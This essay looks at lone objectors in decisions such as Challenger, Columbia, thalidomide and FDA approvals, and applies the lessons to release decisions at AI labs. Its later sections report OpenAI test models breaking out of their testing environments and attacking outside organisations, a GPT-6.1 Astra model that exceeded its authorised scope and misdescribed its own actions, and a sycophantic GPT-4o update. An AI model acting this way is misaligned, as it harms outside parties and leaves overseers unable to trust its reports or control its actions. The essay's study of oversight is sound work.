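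Diamond and colleagues videotaped real juries in 50 civil trials in Arizona, where six of eight jurors can return a verdict. Many majorities kept arguing with jurors whose votes they didn't need, and one jury applauded when its last holdout joined the majority. But on another jury, the foreperson told a dissenter, "All right, no offense, but we are going to ignore you." In a case about a dangerous property, a lone holdout correctly argued that the owner could be liable even if he had believed the site was safe. The majority had enough votes without the holdout, so the jurors stopped discussing what the judge's instruction meant.

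In 16 of the 50 cases, at least one juror opposed part of the verdict. The judges, who recorded their own opinions while the juries deliberated, sided with the dissenters in six of those cases and with the majority in eight. Diamond and colleagues accept that nobody can know who was right, but the dissenters clearly weren't simply being unreasonable. Some dissent also went unrecorded. One foreperson who disagreed with a verdict signed the form as though it were unanimous, explaining, "All they need is six of you." A release committee's minutes could omit a dissent in the same way.

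### Who needs a decision, and who has to prove the case

The default outcome gives one side power regardless of how persuasive it is. Suppose a seven-member committee can act only if everyone agrees, and each member independently has a 40% chance of objecting to an unsafe model. If release requires the committee's approval, one objector can block it, and the committee stops 97% of unsafe models. If the launch goes ahead unless the committee cancels it, the objector needs six other votes, and the committee stops only 0.4⁷, or 0.16%, of unsafe models.

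The burden of proof also affects whether a dissenter can change the decision. Suppose an evaluator persuades everyone that a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A lab that releases models unless they are probably dangerous would still release this one, while a lab that requires 95% confidence that a model is safe would hold it back.

A lab might require a signature for every launch but expect the signer to approve unless somebody has proved that the model is dangerous. A signer who objects can then delay the launch but will have trouble justifying the delay. An objector is in the strongest position when the model can't ship without their consent and they can withhold it simply because the evidence of safety is incomplete.

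Criminal trials put the burden of proof on the prosecution, and this seems to help jurors who favour acquittal. Diamond and colleagues summarise mock-jury research in which a conviction could be relied on only if at least three-quarters of jurors supported it at the start, while an acquittal was likely if half did. Among the dissenting jurors Waters and Hans studied, 35% of those who wanted to acquit held out until the jury hung, compared with 12.5% of those who wanted to convict. Both groups had the same power to block a verdict, so the voting rule can't explain the difference. The burden of proof may have made holding out for acquittal seem more legitimate.

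But it didn't clearly change which side won. In the same trials, juries convicted 89% of the time when a large majority favoured conviction on the first vote, and acquitted 87% of the time when a large majority favoured acquittal.

After a hung jury, the prosecution can try the defendant again. Withholding consent to a release likewise often only delays it. The objector will probably face the same vote a few weeks later, and needs to use those weeks to get the missing test done.

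### The case for one accountable executive

OpenAI's practice of leaving the decision to its chief executive has advantages over a vote. A vote counts every objection equally, but an executive can give more weight to one reproducible test that breaks the safeguards than to six colleagues' general confidence. An executive can also adjust the threshold to the stakes, which a committee with a fixed rule cannot do. For example, the executive can act on a single objection when a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and ask for more support when the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

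Responsibility is also clearer when one executive decides alone, because that person's decision always determines the outcome. Under the one-objection rule, each of the seven reviewers could reasonably expect someone else to catch an unsafe model. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* (2022) describes theoretical work in which voters who all reason about when their own vote would change the outcome reach worse decisions than one of them would alone. A veto holder can also abuse that power by demanding concessions on unrelated matters, or by blocking every release to avoid blame while others bear the consequences of the delays.

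In the seven-reviewer example, an executive who sees every reviewer's verdict can do at least as well as a committee under any of the voting rules by choosing the right threshold. But the reviewers can't see the executive's threshold. If the executive always overrides a lone objector, the lab in effect has a two-objection rule, even if its official policy is to listen to concerns.

The argument for a single decider also depends on the executive being accountable, which requires somebody who can find out which warnings the executive heard and penalize the executive for ignoring them. Even then, the company bears much of the loss from a delay, while outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose an unsafe release would do society 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, but the company would bear only a tenth of that harm and the full loss from the delay. For the executive,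 the unsafe release is then only 10 times as bad as the delay, so the executive waits for a second objection when society would be better off acting on the first.

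## Single objectors in spaceflight, drug approval and nuclear command

Unlike holdout jurors, engineers, drug reviewers and naval officers who object usually have to deal with rank and deadlines as well as the majority. Investigators and historians have reconstructed six of their disputes in enough detail to show who had to agree, what the default was and what evidence the objector had, although in one case the witnesses contradict each other.

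### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to hold back hot gas in a joint of one booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold.

NASA approved launches in four steps. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready, and then project managers, the shuttle programme manager and a senior official at headquarters each reviewed the flight. On paper, the default was therefore not to launch. But everyone had signed by January 27, so anyone with a new worry had to reopen a settled question.

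The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from testimony. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The 53°F flight had leaked more soot past a seal than any other. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold, stiff rubber would close the gap too slowly. But a flight at 75°F had leaked too, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger when asked.

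George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, declined to recommend a launch, which at that point amounted to a veto.

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol's staff took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but each stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided to recommend launching, and Boisjoly testified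 that nobody polled him.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motor was ready to fly. He and his colleagues had the same evidence before and after the break that evening, but they had slipped into looking for proof that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

When Thiokol came back on the line, Stanley Reinartz, the manager of Marshall's shuttle office, asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the call, and the Marshall managers told him they would pass on his concerns as advice. Reinartz had decided not to take the matter to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, although his own deputy had suggested alerting him. Reinartz and a colleague telephoned Aldrich around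 11:30 that night, but they talked about the ships that would recover the boosters. Aldrich and the launch director both testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known, though he had reason to want to believe that after the disaster.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who summarises her study of the original records in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), concluded that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. She found that some engineers had favoured launching but only the opponents had testified. All but two engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers. Thiokol's charts set a limit of 53°F but included data suggesting that the seals would hold at 30°F, and some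 of the same charts had supported earlier decisions to fly. Vaughan also points out that Marshall's managers could have waited until the afternoon, when 40°F to 50°F was forecast, if they had thought a morning launch was unsafe.

Boisjoly testified that he never heard anyone in the room at Thiokol speak in favour of launching. He and Vaughan may both be right, if the engineers who disagreed with him kept quiet. But Vaughan's account makes the objection look both weaker and closer to success than the usual story does. During Thiokol's break, people at the other two sites expected a cancellation, and Marshall's top decision-maker was listing whom he would need to call. The engineers in Utah didn't know this, and people at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, because nobody answered Reinartz's question. One engineer saying "I still disagree" might have stopped the launch,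 although Hardy had promised only to respect the company's position.

The objectors' past recommendations also weakened their case. Vaughan found that they had supported earlier flights despite damaged O-rings, and that each flight made the next level of damage easier to accept. She calls this process the normalization of deviance and considers the first acceptance the critical one. Her account supports the earlier suggestion that a dissenter should object most strongly to a release that would set a precedent.

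### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a large piece of foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. Several engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit. Unless someone in authority acted, the shuttle would land as planned and no pictures would be taken.

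The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | Where the request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group studying the launch film, January 17 | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, in person | Hale asked the military to start planning on January 22; Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, ended the effort |
| Bob White, a manager at a contractor, January 21 | Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager, by phone | Austin asked the military what it would take; Ham's decision ended this too |
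| Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the team assessing the damage, January 21 | Paul Shack, a manager in the engineering directorate, by e-mail | Shack replied the next day that the shuttle programme was not asking for pictures |

NASA made and cancelled its request to the military for pictures within 90 minutes. Before the cancellation, Ham asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She never asked the damage team, whose members all wanted pictures. According to Spaceflight Now, Ham later said she had received no formal request. That is compatible with the board's account, because Rocha's e-mail had gone up the engineering chain of command instead of the mission's.

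A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers therefore had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to find out. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and reminding readers that NASA's safety posters told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

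The next day Barbara Conte, from mission operations, offered to pursue the request through her own managers. According to the board, Rocha said no because he doubted that anyone would change their mind without firm data. Conte raised it anyway. A flight director checked with colleagues and called it "a dead issue". A NASA presentation, however, describes this as a second attempt made at Rocha's request.

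On January 24 the damage team presented its results to a crowded room. The engineers stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that their software was handling debris hundreds of times larger than anything in its database. But they concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, and they had removed a slide asking for pictures. An hour later a manager summarised the results for Ham's team without the charts, and nobody asked a technical question. The reassurance had come from the people with the most serious doubts. A safety evaluator who writes "no threshold crossed" at the top of a report and puts the doubts underneath also risks reassuring readers despite those doubts.

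Columbia broke up during reentry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. Ham had said that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. The board later had NASA study the question, and reported that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been "challenging but feasible" if managers had known about the damage before the seventh day of the flight. Rocha sent his request on the sixth day. Even if managers had approved it immediately, they might have learned of the damage too late, because NASA's scenario assumed that the first pictures would be inconclusive and that astronauts would have to go outside to look.

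NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but didn't challenge the analysis. In 2002 a task force had suggested giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. The board thought the scheme imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch or intervene afterward. NASA later set up a formal process for dissent.

### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application to sell a sleeping pill called thalidomide, which Europeans had been taking since 1957. The supervisors thought it would be an easy application for a beginner.

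The default favoured the manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, because the drug would be approved automatically if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days. The Independent adds that the agency's job at the time was to prove drugs unsafe, not safe. But reviewers could declare an application incomplete. Kelsey did this on November 10, 1960, as her time ran out, and according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, her letter started another 60-day period.

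In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey said that a chemist, a pharmacologist and a physician reviewed each application, and a failure in any one area was enough to hold it. That resembles the rule under which one objection blocks a release, except that the reviewers had to list specific deficiencies and the company could answer them. All three reviewers found problems with thalidomide. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in the company's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the drug was absorbed, since animals might have tolerated large doses only because so little entered their bodies. Kelsey, the physician, thought most of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies.

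The historian Cheryl Warsh (2018) notes that the popular story of one woman against a powerful company leaves out the work of Kelsey's colleagues. As the reviewer, Kelsey signed the letters and took the company's complaints, but her colleagues had independently found faults in the parts of the application they reviewed.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for some time. On May 25 she wrote to Joseph Murray, her contact at Merrell, that the company seemed to have known about evidence of nerve damage without openly disclosing it. WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) quotes Kelsey recalling that Murray thought her letter "slightly libelous".

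Kelsey did not know that thalidomide deformed babies. That news came from Europe late in 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following spring, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reports. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number of children born with malformations at 10,000 or more worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. Kelsey's objections had kept the drug off the American market until doctors elsewhere discovered the harm. Her objections didn't protect everyone, because Merrell had already given tablets to American doctors for what it described as trials.

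Boisjoly had to show that the seals would fail, whereas Kelsey only had to show that the company's evidence was incomplete, which she could do without knowing about the drug's worst danger.

### Two FDA approvals over formal objections

After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 that ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs worked, but it did not give every reviewer a veto. In two later disputes, a senior official could overrule the people who had examined the evidence.

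In April 2016 an advisory committee of outside experts considered eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients with the disease lack a protein called dystrophin. The main study had only 12 patients. The committee voted 7 to 6 that the manufacturer, Sarepta, had not shown that the drug raised dystrophin enough to make a benefit reasonably likely. It also voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results did not show that the drug worked. In another group of patients, average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%.

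The FDA's reviewers opposed approving the drug eteplirsen, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve it. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed through the FDA's procedure for scientific disputes, and the agency's acting chief scientist supported his criticism of the evidence. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug in September 2016. Unger stayed at the agency, but Ronald Farkas, a reviewer who had also criticised the evidence, had left shortly before the approval.

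The approval was conditional on a further trial, with a final report due in 2021, but Sarepta missed that date and kept selling the drug. European regulators refused to approve it in 2018. The override also made the next objection harder to sustain. In 2019 Unger rejected a similar drug from Sarepta, golodirsen, and another senior official reversed him within months.

There was more evidence for aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, but it was contradictory. Biogen stopped two nearly identical trials in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. After analysing more of the data, it found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether they could treat the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. An FDA statistician had also objected.

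In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help them. Its advisers had not voted on that argument. Three of them resigned within days, and one, Aaron Kesselheim, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Another, David Knopman, had not taken part in the vote because he had worked on one of the trials.

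The resignations did not reverse the approval, but the drug failed commercially. In 2022 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, largely limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab. Medicare could refuse to pay for the drug, a power the FDA's advisers lacked. Nobody can say how much the resignations influenced Medicare's decision. The FDA's reasoning gained some support later, when lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, though that result doesn't show that aducanumab works.

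### What caution costs

Holding back a good drug can also kill people. If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year and a reviewer holds it for 18 months, roughly as long as thalidomide was under review, about 1,500 people die who would have lived. Those patients don't know that an FDA decision affected them, while the victims of a bad approval can be identified and can sue. Critics of the agency argue that this makes reviewers too cautious.

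In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more from this than they gained by avoiding useless medicines. Other researchers replied that new drugs had also become rarer in countries without such a law. Still, requiring more evidence can harm patients who are waiting for a drug, as the families who asked the FDA to approve eteplirsen knew. Boys with Duchenne usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens, so waiting for a better trial carried a risk for them even if the reviewers were right about the data.

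Kelsey's delay did relatively little harm, because Americans already had other sleeping pills. Waiting for a warmer day would have delayed NASA and cost it money, but no one would have died. An evaluator who wants to delay an AI model should therefore ask what its users would do without it. The delay does little harm if an earlier model serves them nearly as well, but much more if the new one would help hospitals or fix security flaws that attackers are already using.

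### Submarine B-59

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy forces were trying to make the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear-armed torpedo, surface near Cuba. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns on the Soviet submarines sent there.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine B-59. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down. Arkhipov was a senior officer of the submarine group who happened to be travelling on B-59. According to Peace News, Savitsky needed the consent of the two other senior officers on board before he could fire. If that is correct, Arkhipov had a true veto, and the torpedo would stay in its tube by default.

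The historian Serhii Plokhy later drew on accounts by two more of the submarine's officers, Viktor Mikhailov and Anatoly Leonenko. According to a summary by the popular history writer Tara Ross, B-59 surfaced because its batteries were running low, not because Arkhipov had persuaded the captain. Mikhailov recalled an American plane firing tracer bullets ahead of the submarine, but the plane was dropping flares. Peace News doubts that these accounts contradict Orlov's. It reports that all three men remembered Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared while B-59 was still submerged and then changing his mind, and it says Arkhipov probably played an important part in that change.

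Arkhipov described the events at a conference in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive reads his talk as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo. But Arkhipov emphasised a danger after the submarine had surfaced, when a plane's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. He said the captain might have dived by instinct, and then nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them. The Archive also notes that he played down his own role and how close Savitsky had come to firing. He may have been modest or protecting a colleague, or Orlov may have exaggerated the story.

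There is good evidence that B-59 came dangerously close to using a nuclear weapon, but weaker evidence that one man's refusal prevented it. These witnesses don't fully support the popular story that three officers held a formal vote and only Arkhipov said no.

### The six cases compared

| Case | Could the objector block the decision? | Default | Objector's evidence | Objector's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
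| Challenger | Thiokol could in practice; its engineers could not | No launch on paper; that night, launch unless the engineers proved danger | Soot from one cold flight, but no figures | Below the managers who decided | Launch; seven deaths |
| Columbia | No | No pictures | Film of the impact and a very uncertain analysis | Below the managers, and outside the mission's chain of command | No pictures; seven deaths |
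| Thalidomide | Yes, for 60 days at a time | Approval after 60 days of silence | Gaps in the company's data, then reports of nerve damage | Newest reviewer, but with authority to sign | Company withdrew its application |
| B-59 | Yes, if the reported rule is correct | Torpedo not fired | Judgement of what the Americans were doing | Senior officer alongside the captain | Torpedo not fired |
| Eteplirsen | No | No approval | Small study and a tiny change in protein | Senior reviewer, below the head of the drug centre | Approval; still on sale after the deadline for proof |
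| Aducanumab | No | No approval | Two trials with conflicting results | Outside advisers and an FDA statistician | Approval; Biogen ended sales |

Kelsey and, on most accounts, Arkhipov could block the action by withholding their approval. The other objectors could only try to persuade someone who had the power to go ahead. Rank doesn't explain the results, since Unger held a more senior post than Kelsey had and was still overruled. The drugs at issue at the FDA in 2016 and 2021 could not be sold without approval, but an official above the objectors could still approve them. The quality of the evidence doesn't explain the results either, since Unger had a more direct case against eteplirsen's benefits than Kelsey first had against thalidomide's safety.

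A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in roughly Unger's position. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may be closer to Kelsey's, if the company actually needs that officer's approval to deploy a model. Challenger shows how such an arrangement can fail. NASA needed Thiokol's consent to launch, but the people at Thiokol who understood the seals did not control whether the company gave it.

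Six cases can't establish a rule, and these are not a fair sample. People remember Boisjoly because the shuttle exploded, and Kelsey because thalidomide proved disastrous. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, each with a 5% chance of killing the crew, and managers overrule them every time. On average, five launches end in disaster and make the objectors famous. The other 95 go well, and almost everyone forgets the warnings. Someone who studied only the disasters would think objectors are always right.

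If five of every 100 objections correctly warned of a disaster, heeding all 100 would prevent five disasters and cause 95 needless delays. That is worthwhile if a disaster is more than 19 times as bad as a delay. Researchers can't estimate the actual rate from the famous cases. They would need a record of every objection, including those that managers overruled without harm and those that delayed something safe.

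## What happened when staff objected to releases at AI labs

An objection influenced a release decision only if the decision was still open when the objector spoke, the deciders were leaning the other way, and the objection changed the outcome. A delay, a narrower launch or an extra test that altered the plan would all count as changes. A stopped launch does not by itself show that an objection had influence, because every executive may have seen the same alarming test result and agreed at once, or the model may have been late anyway.

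Outsiders can usually tell whether a decision was still open, because launch dates come out eventually. They sometimes learn what the deciders wanted at first. They can rarely tell whether the objection made the difference, since that means knowing what the lab would have done without it. The public record contains six reasonably well-documented cases from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. (OpenAI's 2023 board crisis isn't one of them, because the directors acted against the chief executive and not against a particular launch.)

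### Bard and the rewritten assessment

Google hurried to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard, which it opened to some users on March 21, 2023. In April, the New York Times reported that two Google employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop the launch. They thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and their risk assessment recommended that Google hold it back. According to people familiar with the process, Jen Gennai, who ran the reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

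Gennai disputed this. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

The decision was still open, and the reviewers clearly opposed the release. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, which would mean the reviewers won a concession. But Google had already called Bard experimental when it announced the chatbot on February 6, so their March assessment can't have produced that label. At most, they may have affected the guardrails or the number of people who got early access.

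The reviewers' recommendation did not reach senior leaders as written in either version. The people who approved the launch may not have known that two specialists wanted to stop it. Similarly, a manager's summary of the Columbia engineers' work left out their doubts. The dispute at Google was also about whether reviewers had the authority to recommend against a launch. If they may only describe risks, a supervisor can delete their conclusion and say they had no authority to draw it.

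Many colleagues agreed with the two reviewers. Bloomberg reported that in February an employee had asked colleagues in an internal message group not to launch Bard, calling it "worse than useless", and that nearly 7,000 people saw the message. Asch's subjects needed only one ally to speak up, but they were all in the room where people gave their answers. Even thousands of sympathetic colleagues do little to help an objector if none of them takes part in the decision.

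### Good numbers and a bad feeling

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on May 2 it published an unusually frank account of the mistake.

OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good before the launch, and so had its A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company wrote that it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and that launching was the wrong call.

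It is easy to see why the numbers won, but they were poor evidence on the point that mattered. People tend to like flattery, at least at first, so an A/B test can favour a sycophantic model because of its flaw. Suppose one update in five has a serious flaw of this kind. Users prefer 90% of the flawed updates and 80% of the sound ones. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 15% of the sound ones. When users like an update and testers don't, the odds that it is flawed are:

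1/4 × 0.9/0.8 × 0.6/0.15 = 9/8

The update is then slightly more likely to be flawed than sound. The testers' vague feeling quadrupled the odds of a flaw, while the favourable A/B result, though precise, barely changed them. These figures are invented. A lab would need its own records to find out how often its testers' unease is justified, and without them it has no good reason to assume that it rarely is.

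The testers did not change the decision to release the update. It isn't clear that they opposed the launch, since OpenAI says they raised a concern but doesn't say that anyone argued for a delay. OpenAI withdrew the update because of how it behaved once the public was using it.

However, the episode changed the rules for later launches. OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, on qualitative evidence if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". A tester who felt uneasy about the next model could point to this published commitment. OpenAI did not specify how many testers had to be uneasy, or how uneasy, and left that judgement to its leaders.

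### Adult mode and too many reasons to stop

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the vice-president who led OpenAI's product policy team had opposed the plan. She had told colleagues that she doubted the company could keep adult material away from teenagers or reliably block content that exploited children. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. According to the newspaper, the company told her it was for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called absolutely false. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

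OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being also objected. In March the Journal reported that the council had unanimously warned the company in January that users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. The software meant to identify minors had at one point classed about 12% of them as adults.

By then, OpenAI had moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026 and later postponed it again. Later in March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely.

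Objectors came closest to getting what they wanted with adult mode, but it is hard to say that they caused the result. OpenAI had already postponed the launch once before the council's warning, saying it needed to improve its age checks. The company was also cutting side projects to concentrate on its main products, and the Financial Times reported that investors as well as staff had misgivings. Any one of these might have been enough. If so, removing one would have changed nothing, and a strict reading of the third condition would deny influence to all of them, which seems too harsh on the objectors. If executives were weighing the product's revenue against its risks, a unanimous warning from their own advisers probably made it easier to drop.

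The age checks' 12% error rate may have mattered more than the objectors did. When the vice-president said that teenagers would get through, colleagues could treat it as one person's opinion about a system still under development. The error rate supported the same argument with a figure, and on a service with hundreds of millions of users, supporters of the feature could hardly dismiss the errors as rare exceptions.

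### Warnings about how OpenAI tested its models

Some objections concern how a lab prepares a release rather than whether to release a finished model. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked outside organisations, two employees emailed top executives to say nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carried its report. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

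This case clearly meets the first two conditions but not the third. There were two objectors, and in Moscovici's experiments a minority of two was far more effective than a minority of one. They put the warning in writing and sent it to people with the authority to act. But the executives reportedly responded by citing the schedule, a concern that better evidence of a risk doesn't by itself address. To change the decision, the two would have had to show that the risk justified missing a release date, or find a form of monitoring that caused no delay.

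Staff who object to missing safeguards usually have no evidence to show colleagues until the safeguards are needed, whereas evaluators of a finished model can show what it did. The Thiokol engineers who objected on the eve of the Challenger launch also had evidence, in photographs of soot that had leaked past the booster seals on earlier flights.

It isn't clear which executives sent the reply. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to a Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. According to the same summary, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and had slowed some of its AI development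 while it improved its research and testing.

Earlier warnings seem to have met the same response. Five people told Reuters that staff had raised security worries with OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, 2026). Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. These complaints were about how easily outsiders could get at the company's secrets, so they do not show that anyone predicted the later breakouts. They do suggest that executives had already heard, in other forms, the unwelcome argument that the two employees made in 2026.

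Under OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules, staff pause an activity if they can't quickly show that a serious alarm is false. The rules address much the same weakness that the two employees had described. By then, the models' behavior had already provided evidence of it. The employees' warning may have helped the company see what to fix, but nothing public links it to the new rules.

### Two releases that labs stopped

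On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. In tests, Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and to organisations that maintain widely used software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

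Anthropic's testers established how well the model could hack, and its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, published technical findings. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer determine deployment plans, so they presumably approved the restriction. But Anthropic announced the decision as "we" and did not name anyone who had to be persuaded against a general release.

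Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with each model, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so nobody could have won an argument for it by pointing to a rule. Either the leaders favoured caution from the start or somebody persuaded them on the merits, and the public evidence fits either explanation. Anthropic also gave up much less by restricting the model than it would have by cancelling it, because it kept some customers and drew enormous attention to what the model could do.

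Anthropic's restriction on Mythos gave later objectors a precedent. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the release to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. But restricted releases vary widely, and OpenAI expected to open GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had also slowed the release to add safety testing after its August finding about the model's hacking ability.

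On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the next Astra model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, one for each problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, adds that it sometimes described its own actions inaccurately.

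OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). This account doesn't establish how many of them wanted to stop the release rather than just report a bad score. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the press accounts don't name the person who made it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that would have been the chief executive or a delegate.

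Perhaps nobody needed much persuading. That same month, Altman had joined Amodei and other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. OpenAI was under scrutiny because its test agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so launching a deceptive model that often exceeded its instructions would have been awkward. Customers already had a strong model in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks. Cancelling the launch also would not waste the whole investment. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and build later versions of GPT-6 on it.

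But stopping had drawbacks for OpenAI. Its developer conference was due the next day, and Jackson notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. He rejects the suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety. If he is right, someone at OpenAI may well have argued for launching on time. An evaluator or safety executive who answered that argument would meet all three conditions, but no public account describes such an exchange.

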